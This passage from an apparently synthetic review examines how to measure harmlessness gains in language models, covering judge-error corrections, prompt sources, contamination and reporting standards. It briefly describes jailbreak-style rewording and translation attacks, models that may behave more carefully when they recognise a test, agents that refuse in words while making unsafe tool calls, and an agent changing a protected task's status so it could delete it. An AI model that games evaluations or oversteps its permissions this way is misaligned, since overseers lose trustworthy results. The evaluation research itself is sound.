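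Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone, assuming it can label unlimited responses. A judge that is equally accurate on harmless and harmful responses must be right more than about 85% of the time if half the responses are harmless, and more than about 98% of the time if 98% are. On win rates from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges.

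Rare harm also makes it hard to certify a model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They calculate the share of responses the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for uncertainty in both the flagged rate and the judge's error rates. For a model to pass a 25% limit on harmful responses, with a 5% risk of passing it wrongly, the judge in the example may flag at most 20.3% of the 2,000 responses.

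If the limit on the harmful rate is 5%, a model passes only if the judge flags at most 5.7% of its responses. The judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, so even a model that produced no harmful responses would pass only narrowly. A model would need a true harmful rate of about 0.9% or less to have at least an even chance of passing.

Some researchers treat the corrected figure as a secondary result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assigned task, used a judge that flagged too many violations. Its primary results are the uncorrected rate and a lower bound based on violations that automatic checks confirmed. It reports the corrected rate separately to show how much the judge's errors might matter.

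### When training changes the judge's error rates

The correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new responses as on the calibration set. Preference training can make this assumption false, because it changes the tone of responses, and tone affects judges' verdicts. The HarmBench classifier, for example, missed far more harmful responses once they read like stories.

Suppose training changes only the tone of the example model's responses. The true harmless rate stays at 70% and the judge's sensitivity at 95%, but its specificity on the new responses drops to 60%. The judge would then rate 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5% of responses harmless, up from 72.5% before training. A paper would report this as a gain of 6 points, although the model is no safer.

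The correction gives the correct rate when it uses error rates measured on the new model's responses: (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 70%. With the old error rates, it gives 78%, which increases the false gain from 6 points to 8.

The answer can even have the wrong sign. Suppose training also makes the model slightly less safe, so that the true harmless rate falls to 66%. The judge now reports 76.3%. These are the estimates of the change from the old model, with 2,000 judged responses from each model and 200 human labels in each calibration set:

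| Method | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | +3.8 points | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Corrected, old model's calibration set for both | +5.1 points | 1.4 to 8.7 |
| Corrected, separate calibration sets | −4.0 points | −14.9 to 6.9 |

The true change is −4 points. The first two methods give the wrong sign with high confidence. The third is right on average but too imprecise to show whether the model got better or worse.

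Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses this use of one calibration set for two models, called shared calibration. It is tempting because it halves the number of human labels. The resulting error in the new model's corrected rate is:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / J

The changes are from the old model's responses to the new model's, and J is the value for the old model. In the example where only tone changed, the error is 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.75, or 8 points.

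Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the values differ, but equal values are not enough. If a judge becomes more lenient, so that sensitivity rises from 85% to 95% and specificity falls from 90% to 80%, J stays at 0.75. The reported rate still rises by 10 points whatever the true rate is, and shared calibration increases this to 13 points.

Fiedler's case study concerns exam questions, not safety. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Judge models saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct choice. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth.

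On biology, Gemma was right 4.8 points more often than Qwen. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's calibration set widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3. Using a separate calibration set for each model gave a difference near zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

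The biology judge was so poor that checking J would have given a clear warning. The mathematics questions gave no such warning, because the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma was ahead by only 0.3 points, but shared calibration with the same judge put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6.

Safety evaluators also rely on errors being similar across models. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference to cancel some of the shared error, but this doesn't remove error that differs between systems.

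Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups of responses, such as short and long ones, and correcting each group's results before combining them. Researchers could do the same for responses with and without an opening apology. This would correct for a change in how common apologies are, but only if the researchers thought to group responses that way.

### Prediction-powered inference

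The main alternative is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. Researchers have people label a random sample of a model's responses and subtract the people's harmless rate on that sample from the judge's. They then subtract this difference from the judge's rate on the other responses.

For the model whose tone changed, people would call about 140 of 200 responses harmless and the judge would call 157 harmless, a difference of 8.5 points. Subtracting this difference from the reported 78.5% gives 70%.

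A refinement called PPI++ also chooses how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled ones)

If λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI, and if λ is 0, it ignores the judge. The best λ falls as J falls, so a useless judge adds no noise and the estimate relies on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does better still.

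These are the approximate margins of error for a model with a true harmless rate of 70%, using 200 random human labels and 2,000 further verdicts from the judge:

| Method | Specificity 80% | Specificity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±5.9 points | ±8.8 points |
| PPI | ±4.7 points | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points | ±5.2 points |

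With the weaker judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than discarding the judge's verdicts, while PPI++ still gets some benefit from them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted whether users preferred Claude Opus 4 to another model. The judges were poor predictors, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The researchers calibrated on 10% of the human votes, about 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, those human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak added little or nothing.

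PPI has a stricter requirement: its human-labeled responses must resemble those in the test, including the mix of harmless and harmful ones. Suppose researchers calibrate on an older collection in which only half the responses are harmless. The judge, which correctly labels 95% of harmless responses and 80% of harmful ones, would label 57.5% of the collection harmless, so PPI would subtract 7.5 points. That would lower the old model's reported 72.5% to 65%, instead of the correct 70%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 70%, because it uses the judge's accuracy on each kind of response and not the mix. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of this situation, it was the only one of five methods that remained unbiased.

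The Rogan-Gladen correction suits researchers who must reuse older labels and have good reason to think the judge's accuracy carries over. PPI++ is the better choice if they can label a random sample of each model's responses. Labeling these samples is usually the right design for a safety comparison, since training may have changed the features of the responses that mislead the judge.

PPI++ doesn't fully correct a judge's errors either. In the example where the true harmless rate fell by 4 points, 200 labels per model would give an interval of −10.9 to 2.9, which is narrower than before but still too wide to show whether the rate rose or fell. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

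### When the human labels are wrong or disputed

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. Even a perfect judge would appear to make errors if it were checked against people who mislabel 10% of harmless responses and 10% of harmful ones. If 70% of responses are harmless, its sensitivity would appear to be 95% and its specificity 79%, almost the same as those of the judge in the worked example. The correction would then change its accurate estimate of 70% to 66%.

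*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for the people's errors too, but only if researchers know how often people make each kind of mistake, and if the people's mistakes are independent of the judge's. An apologetic tone that misled both would violate the independence condition. To estimate the people's error rates, researchers would need a better source of labels, such as specialists with more time.

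No better source exists for many responses about harm, because reasonable people disagree about them. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and Feng and colleagues leave the problem to future work. A common rule is to take the majority label, which hides how divided the annotators were. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling human ratings this way often made judge models appear to match or surpass people on items where the raters disagreed, although its experiments used summaries of computer code.

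One person may also find two labels reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared the usual method, in which raters must choose one label, with letting them select every label they consider reasonable. The second method separates a rater who is sure that a comment is toxic from one who could defend either answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover this information from forced choices unless the instructions state how to resolve such cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option.

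The rating format affected which judge looked best. On a test of toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when raters had to choose one label, but Mistral Small ranked first when raters could select both. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new one.

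A correction can mistake reasonable differences in judgment for errors. Suppose that of 100 responses, 60 are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly harmful, and 20 could reasonably count as either. If people split the last group evenly, their harmless rate is 70%. If a judge labels that whole group harmful, its harmless rate is 60%. The correction raises this to 70%, although all of the judge's labels were reasonable.

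Guerdan and colleagues would leave that decision to whoever uses the results. A content moderator, for instance, might want to count every borderline comment as toxic. The choice can determine whether a model's measured harmlessness improves at all. If training changes the shares of harmless, harmful and borderline responses from 60%, 20% and 20% to 66%, 20% and 14%, the harmless rate rises by 6 points when borderline responses count as harmful, but stays at 80% when they count as harmless.

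## Does a gain on the dataset carry over to other prompts and uses?

Even a perfectly accurate harmful-response rate describes only the prompts in the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish three claims that researchers might base on such a rate. They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that other patients would benefit is an inference, and calling the treatment better is a judgement that may also depend on side effects and cost.

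The same three claims can follow a gain in harmlessness:

| Claim | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | On these 500 prompts, the judge flagged 20% of the old model's responses and 12% of the new one's | Correct counting |
| Inferential | The new model will give users fewer harmful responses | Test prompts that resemble users' prompts, and a reliable judge |
| Evaluative | The new model is safer | A rate that also covers the harms that matter |

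A confidence interval supports the second claim only for prompts of the same kind as those in the test.

### When two safety rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, the target quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence. Second, each reported rate must validly measure its target quantity.

A target quantity depends on what counts as harmful, which requests the test represents, the conditions (such as the system prompt and temperature), and how the researchers combine several responses to one request. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of responding harmfully each time, whatever the request. If researchers sample five responses per request and count a failure when any of them is harmful, they will report about 9.6%. Other researchers sample one response per request from model B and report 5%. Model B is two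 and a half times as likely as model A to give a harmful response, even though its reported failure rate is lower.

A paper that tests its old and new models in the same way usually avoids this problem. But the quantity it compares must still be a reasonable measure of safety. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, researchers could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such responses precisely, but that rate would not be a reasonable measure of safety.

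The second condition can fail because the judge makes mistakes or because the prompts don't represent the intended requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation and found that many were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that OpenAI's policy clearly forbade answering one and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model could improve its score on these prompts by refusing requests it should answer.

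### Where the prompts come from

HH's harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke a model from 2022, and many of the later messages in each conversation follow up on that model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues recruited workers in the United States and discouraged repetition, and they suspect this led experienced workers to more esoteric conversations. This added variety, but it also made how often a subject appears in HH weak evidence of how often users raise it. The standard test set is 5% of the same collection.

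Language models wrote most of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. Alpaca3-70B produced 63.6% of them and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored another 14.0%. Ji and colleagues gave the generating model guidelines and examples for each harm category and asked for three prompts at a time, ranging from minor to severe harm. They also had Alpaca3-70B add context to make the prompts longer and more varied. The mix of subjects and severities therefore reflects the researchers' design.

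The mix can decide whether a model appears to improve. In this invented example, training makes a model much safer on requests for help with crime and slightly less safe on ordinary requests for advice:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to crime requests | 40% | 10% |
| Harmful responses to ordinary requests | 1% | 2% |
| Overall, if 90% of prompts are about crime | 36.1% | 9.2% |
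| Overall, if 1% of prompts are about crime | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Each overall comparison is correct for its own mix of prompts. A developer who knows the mix in real use can reweight the results if the test includes enough prompts of each kind.

The test set for Safe RLHF had three parts: prompts written for 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that the researchers had excluded from training, and 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. Those rounds also supplied training prompts, so the large fall in harmful responses from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 was measured partly on the kinds of attack that the training targeted.

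The project also shows that a model can do well on one dataset and still have weaknesses elsewhere. After the first round of training, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model, then added to the data successful prompts that exposed vulnerabilities the original data didn't cover.

### Overlap between training and test prompts

Some test prompts also appear in training data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, checked a collection of safety text that they used for training against three sets of test prompts:

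| Test set | Prompts also in the training text | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 | 19.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3 of 200 | 1.5% |
| AdvBench | 2 of 520 | 0.4% |

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, treats a training set as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of any test. Here, the overlap exceeds 2% only for BeaverTails. Removing the overlapping prompts lowered the measured benefit of the safety text from 9.1 to 8.2 points, so memorised test prompts explain little of the benefit.

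Reward models' training data can also overlap with the benchmarks used to test them. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 prompts in one part of its preference data may have overlapped with RewardBench. Its developers removed the affected pairs and released a new version. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists WildChat, a collection of user conversations, as contaminated with safety tests. That finding came from a search for shared runs of eight words or word fragments, which can miss reworded requests.

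Datasets can also be related without sharing exact prompts. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, BeaverTails was built from Anthropic's data, so it isn't a fully independent test of a model trained on HH.

Another shortcut can inflate the accuracy of models that classify responses as safe or harmful. If some prompts nearly always receive harmful answers, a classifier can guess the label from the prompt without reading the response. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* by putting all responses to the same prompt in either the training data or the test data. Kadadekar then kept only BeaverTails prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one of each. Classifiers given only the prompt could predict the label well on the full datasets but performed near chance on these matched ones.

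Matching doesn't remove every shortcut. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a simple classifier using 12 surface features, such as length and punctuation, still gave a random safe response a better score than a random unsafe one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

There is good evidence that some gains carry over to other collections of prompts. Zhao and colleagues left BeaverTails and WildJailbreak out of their main safety averages because those tests shared sources with the training data. The large falls in attack success they report come from the remaining tests.

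### The same request in other words

Zhou and colleagues studied 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent identical texts to five models. The table shows the percentage of requests that received useful harmful help, with averages calculated from the rates for the five forms:

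| Model | Original wording | Average of five forms | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

Between 5% and 13% of the requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in another. When the researchers repeated the original wording five times for two of the models, no new unsafe results appeared, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

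Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing with the usual single wording underestimates unsafe behaviour. That is true of the number of requests a persistent user could get answered by trying all five forms. But for the two GPT models, the original wording gave a close estimate of how often a user gets harmful help from one form chosen at random, and for the other three models it gave an overestimate.

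The table also shows why two rates should be compared only when they measure the same thing. GPT-4o mini had a lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro both for the original wording (7.6% against 14.9%) and for any of the five forms (16.8% against 27.8%). Comparing GPT-4o mini's 16.8% for any of the five forms with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.9% for the original wording would make GPT-4o mini look worse.

Some rewordings may have made the requests less harmful. The judge model found that 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% of the other versions. Counting only the versions that kept the original intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure for any form from 27.8% to 25.9%. The study compares finished models, so it can't show how much of a particular training gain carries over to reworded requests. To measure that, researchers would have to test a model on several wordings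 of the requests before and after training.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe help from 7.6% to 13.5%. The rates for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose by about one percentage point or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 14.9% to 7.8%, even though its refusal rate also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%. The refusal rate alone would have suggested that this model was less safe in Chinese.

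These results may not apply to languages with less training data. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safety training about 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into such languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer models handle translated requests better, and note that earlier studies often didn't check whether the translations kept their harmful meaning.

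Neither Zhou and colleagues' test nor Safe RLHF covers longer conversations. HH does, and Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange than on later ones, where accuracy was nearly constant. This is encouraging for the reward model, but it doesn't show that a trained language model will keep refusing someone who persists.

A low rate of harmful responses can be much less reassuring when users keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful response and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse every version of a request for the same reason, or a user may learn from each refusal how to word the next request, so a test for this kind of use has to measure whole conversations.

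### From refusing in words to acting with tools

An AI agent can call tools that look up records, send money or change files. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open models that refused a harmful request in chat would also avoid acting on it. They wrote matching requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each model five tools for the relevant field. They then used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 kinds of forbidden action, such as requesting protected health data or bypassing an approval.

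| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same refusal rate in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often. Command R made unsafe calls at a low rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

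Some of the difference may come from wording, because the tool versions of the requests also named specific tools. When the system prompt contained safety reminders instead of neutral instructions, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but it was still 39% for Qwen.

A model can even refuse a request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same response. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found such cases in *Mind the GAP*. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same pattern in open models, which called a search tool and then declined in words. Anyone who graded only the text would count these responses as safe.

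Safety training on text can still reduce harmful tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, training on written refusals did so in three combinations of model and training method, without disrupting the harmless behaviour the researchers tested. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to every model, and the experiment used only one training seed. A developer therefore needs to check tool calls directly, even after a large safety gain in chat.

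### Safety after further training

Companies often train a finished model again for their own purposes. Fraser and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction data could make models less safe, and preference data about helpfulness can have the same effect.

Lu and colleagues trained copies of a one-billion-parameter model on different text in the last stage of pretraining, then gave them all the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, a copy that had finished pretraining on safety text refused no more harmful requests than one that had finished on web text.

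The researchers next applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rewards helpfulness. The average refusal rate on three sets of harmful prompts fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. When they instead used reinforcement learning to teach arithmetic, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points. Two models with the same safety score can therefore lose very different amounts of safety in later training.

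The timing of the safety text made a large difference. The refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts fell by 34.8 points during DPO when the safety text came last, and by 50.7 points when ordinary web text followed it. The benefit also shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of pretraining, and almost disappeared in a model that had already processed about 4 trillion tokens.

More refusals didn't necessarily mean less harm. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate harm classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two copies' outputs.

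Zhao and colleagues report a more positive result with larger models, which they taught safety and general reasoning together before instruction training. These models largely kept their safety when later instruction training contained only general data, and kept much of it after reinforcement learning without safety rewards. The original models lost substantially more safety under the same reinforcement learning. So a gain can last through later training, but a test on the day of release can't show whether it will.

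### Safety scores and general capability

A model may score better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability across dozens of models. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The concern depends on the test. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request for a weapon, but it can also write better instructions if it complies. Zhao and colleagues' results give some idea of how much capability could explain in their case. They report the attack success rate alongside a general capability score, which averages seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills:

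| Qwen3 model | Capability before | Attack success before | Capability after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 29.8 | 30.4% | 58.6 | 8.4% |
| 4B | 47.6 | 34.1% | 73.1 | 6.6% |
| 8B | 70.3 | 25.4% | 77.1 | 4.9% |

Training improved both safety and capability, so greater capability could explain some of the safety gain. But the original 8B model was more capable than the trained 1.7B model and still gave harmful responses about three times as often. Before training, attack success also didn't fall steadily as capability rose. Both comparisons suggest that most of the gain came from something other than general capability, though they cover only three models from one family.

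A cleaner comparison would involve training a second copy of each model on the general data alone. If the two copies ended up equally capable, any difference in their harmful responses would be better evidence that the safety data had worked.

### When a model recognises a test

A test result can also fail to carry over if the model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best of the models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. This ability makes it possible for a model to act differently in tests, but doesn't prove that it does.

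Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and to 10% otherwise. If it recognises half the test prompts, its measured rate is 5.5%. If training raises that share to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. Users whose harmful requests don't look like tests would still get harmful responses 10% of the time.

A model may easily recognise blunt requests for bombs or stolen passwords as tests, because few ordinary conversations look like them. New prompts from the same source would have the same problem. Researchers could compare results on the dataset with results on requests from real use, or check whether making a test look more realistic raises the harmful-response rate.

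### Harms that chat datasets leave out

PKU-SafeRLHF covers 19 categories of harm, but each label applies to a written response to a prompt, and some harms don't show up in that text. For example, a false statement that a calculation was checked can look harmless to an annotator who has no record of what the model did.

Workers who label responses can miss even simple falsehoods. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A dataset labelled this way provides little evidence about deception, especially when a worker would need expert knowledge or access to the model's earlier actions to detect it.

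Agents can also do harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary goals in a simulated environment with tools. GPT-4, as judge, classified behaviour as unsafe in 22% to 33% of cases. One agent that had to delete tasks tried to change the status of a protected task so that it could delete that one too.

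In another experiment, the models repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic in over half the runs for every model. Wan and colleagues reduced unsafe behaviour in the tool tasks to between 4% and 7% by having each model list safety constraints before starting and then search for actions that respected them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not directly address this problem, because these tasks contained no harmful request to refuse.

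## What should a report of a harmlessness gain contain?

AI companies already publish part of what a reader needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with a matching set of safe requests to measure over-refusal. Anthropic tested each model both without a system prompt, as a developer might use it, and with the instructions it has on the company's chat site, claude.ai. The harmful-response rates below are 100% minus the harmless rates in the card.

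| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmfully 46% more often than Opus 5, but on claude.ai it did so 68% less often. Both figures are accurate, so a single percentage means little unless the reader knows the conditions under which it was measured.

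Anthropic also explains the worse result, attributing most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse and then add practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. The company graded strictly, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. Readers who see such advice as harm reduction can discount part of the gap, which they couldn't do if they had only the rate.

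The card is less clear about uncertainty. The harmless rate for Fable 5.1 is 94.67% ± 0.73, but neither the table nor its caption defines the ± figure. If it is a 95% margin, the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 has an interval of about 0.9 to 2.4 points. If it is one standard error, the interval is about 0.2 to 3.1 points. The over-refusal rate of 0% has no margin, and readers can't calculate one because the table omits the number of prompts.

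### Prompts that the old model failed

OpenAI built the main safety test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It reports the share of safe responses for the new model and earlier ones, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also charts safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and gives 95% intervals for one test of known jailbreaks.

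These are good practices, but choosing prompts that earlier models failed also exaggerates the new model's gain. OpenAI acknowledges this about its jailbreak test, where it expected earlier models to do badly because attackers had written the prompts to defeat them.

Testing only on prompts that one model failed can heavily bias a comparison against that model. Suppose an old and a new model each respond harmfully to 10% of all prompts, including 4% on which both do. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model's harmful-response rate would be 100% and the new model's would be 40%. On a test made only of the new model's failures, the rates would be reversed. To measure a gain fairly, researchers need to choose prompts without regard to which model fails on them, or search equally hard for failures in both.

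OpenAI generated half of the jailbreak prompts with an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so the test also covers attacks that Astra hadn't trained against.

### Scores from different years

Only figures from the same card can be compared, because Anthropic routinely updates its tests and OpenAI changes its prompts, policies and graders. Both companies therefore publish new figures for older models alongside the new model's. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, Anthropic reported a slight improvement in the harmless rate, from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76%. The 94.67% for Fable 5.1 comes from a different card, so it doesn't show that the company's models became less safe.

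### One result against four baselines

Academic papers usually compare more training methods than system cards do, so researchers can choose which one to use as a baseline. Hu and colleagues' method gave Llama 3.1 8B an average harmful-response rate of 0.81% across 20 kinds of attack and plain requests.

| Baseline | Baseline's rate | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no instruction training | 39.02% | 38.21 | 98% |
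| Ordinary safety examples | 9.22% | 8.41 | 91% |
| Safety examples with written reasoning | 5.42% | 4.61 | 85% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1.00% | 0.19 | 19% |

Hu and colleagues report all of these rates, so readers can choose the comparison that fits their question. Someone who wants to know what the new form of DPO adds needs the last row.

Zhao and colleagues report relative reductions in their abstract and the rates themselves in a table. Two of their models have the same reduction, 81%, but one still responds harmfully to 6.6% of requests and the other to 4.9%.

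Neither paper's main results include a test of over-refusal. Hu and colleagues measure usefulness by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues measure it by their general capability score. A model could do well on both and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to select their training pairs and to judge the results. Zhao and colleagues filtered their training text with Qwen3-32B and graded the trained models with GPT-4.1-mini, so their models had less opportunity to learn the grader's preferences.

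### A reporting standard

The following items would let a reader interpret a claimed gain. Most take a sentence to write or a little computing time, but human labels and repeated training are expensive.

| What to report | Why it matters | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The target quantity: which requests, harms, languages and settings | A change of system prompt can reverse a comparison | A few sentences |
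| The baseline, and how ties count if there is a win rate | The same model can show a 98% or a 19% reduction | A sentence, plus one training run for a strong rival method |
| Harmful-response rates for both models, by severity | A win rate can rise without any fall in harm, and fewer mild harms can hide more severe ones | More detailed labelling |
| Helpfulness and over-refusal for the same two models | A model that refuses everything does no harm | A few hundred safe requests |
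| The judge's name, version and instructions, and its error rates on each model's responses | Training can change how often the judge is wrong | Human labels for both models |
| Intervals, what they cover, and the numbers of prompts and training runs | The gain may be luck | Almost nothing for the intervals, a lot for more runs |
| Results from a judge that played no part in training | The model may have learned to please the first judge | A second set of automatic verdicts |
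| Results on prompts from another source | The gain may be limited to prompts like those in training | A second, smaller test |
| The verdict on every prompt for both models | Readers can compute paired intervals and find mistakes | A data file, with dangerous text removed |

The advice to state the target quantity follows Chouldechova and colleagues, and the paired comparison follows Miller. Most of the items about the judge come from Fiedler's checklist for evaluations by judge models. Authors should state whether a figure is the judge's raw output or a corrected estimate, name any correction, and give the number of human labels behind it. If they used one set of labels to correct the figures for two models, they should justify it. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J with intervals, and the difference in J between the models.

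Under Fiedler's last item, authors should weaken their conclusion if the judge is weak or its accuracy differs between the models, rather than pick the correction that gives the best result. They should apply the same rule to the other items. If over-refusal doubled, for example, the abstract should mention that as well as the fall in harm.

Choosing the target quantity also settles practical questions about the test. In August 2026, OpenAI explained that it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting its products use, because most use happens there, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but the results describe different conditions. Anthropic averages results with and without extended reasoning when users can choose between them. Fable 5.1 always reasons first, so comparing it with a model that offers both settings includes the effect of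 that difference.

Companies disclose less about judges. OpenAI describes an automatic scoring tool on its evaluations hub, and Anthropic refers readers to an earlier card for most of its method. Neither gives the judge's error rates beside the main safety results. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts from each area and found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. Reading transcripts can reveal problems that a rate misses, but it doesn't show how often the automatic judge was wrong.

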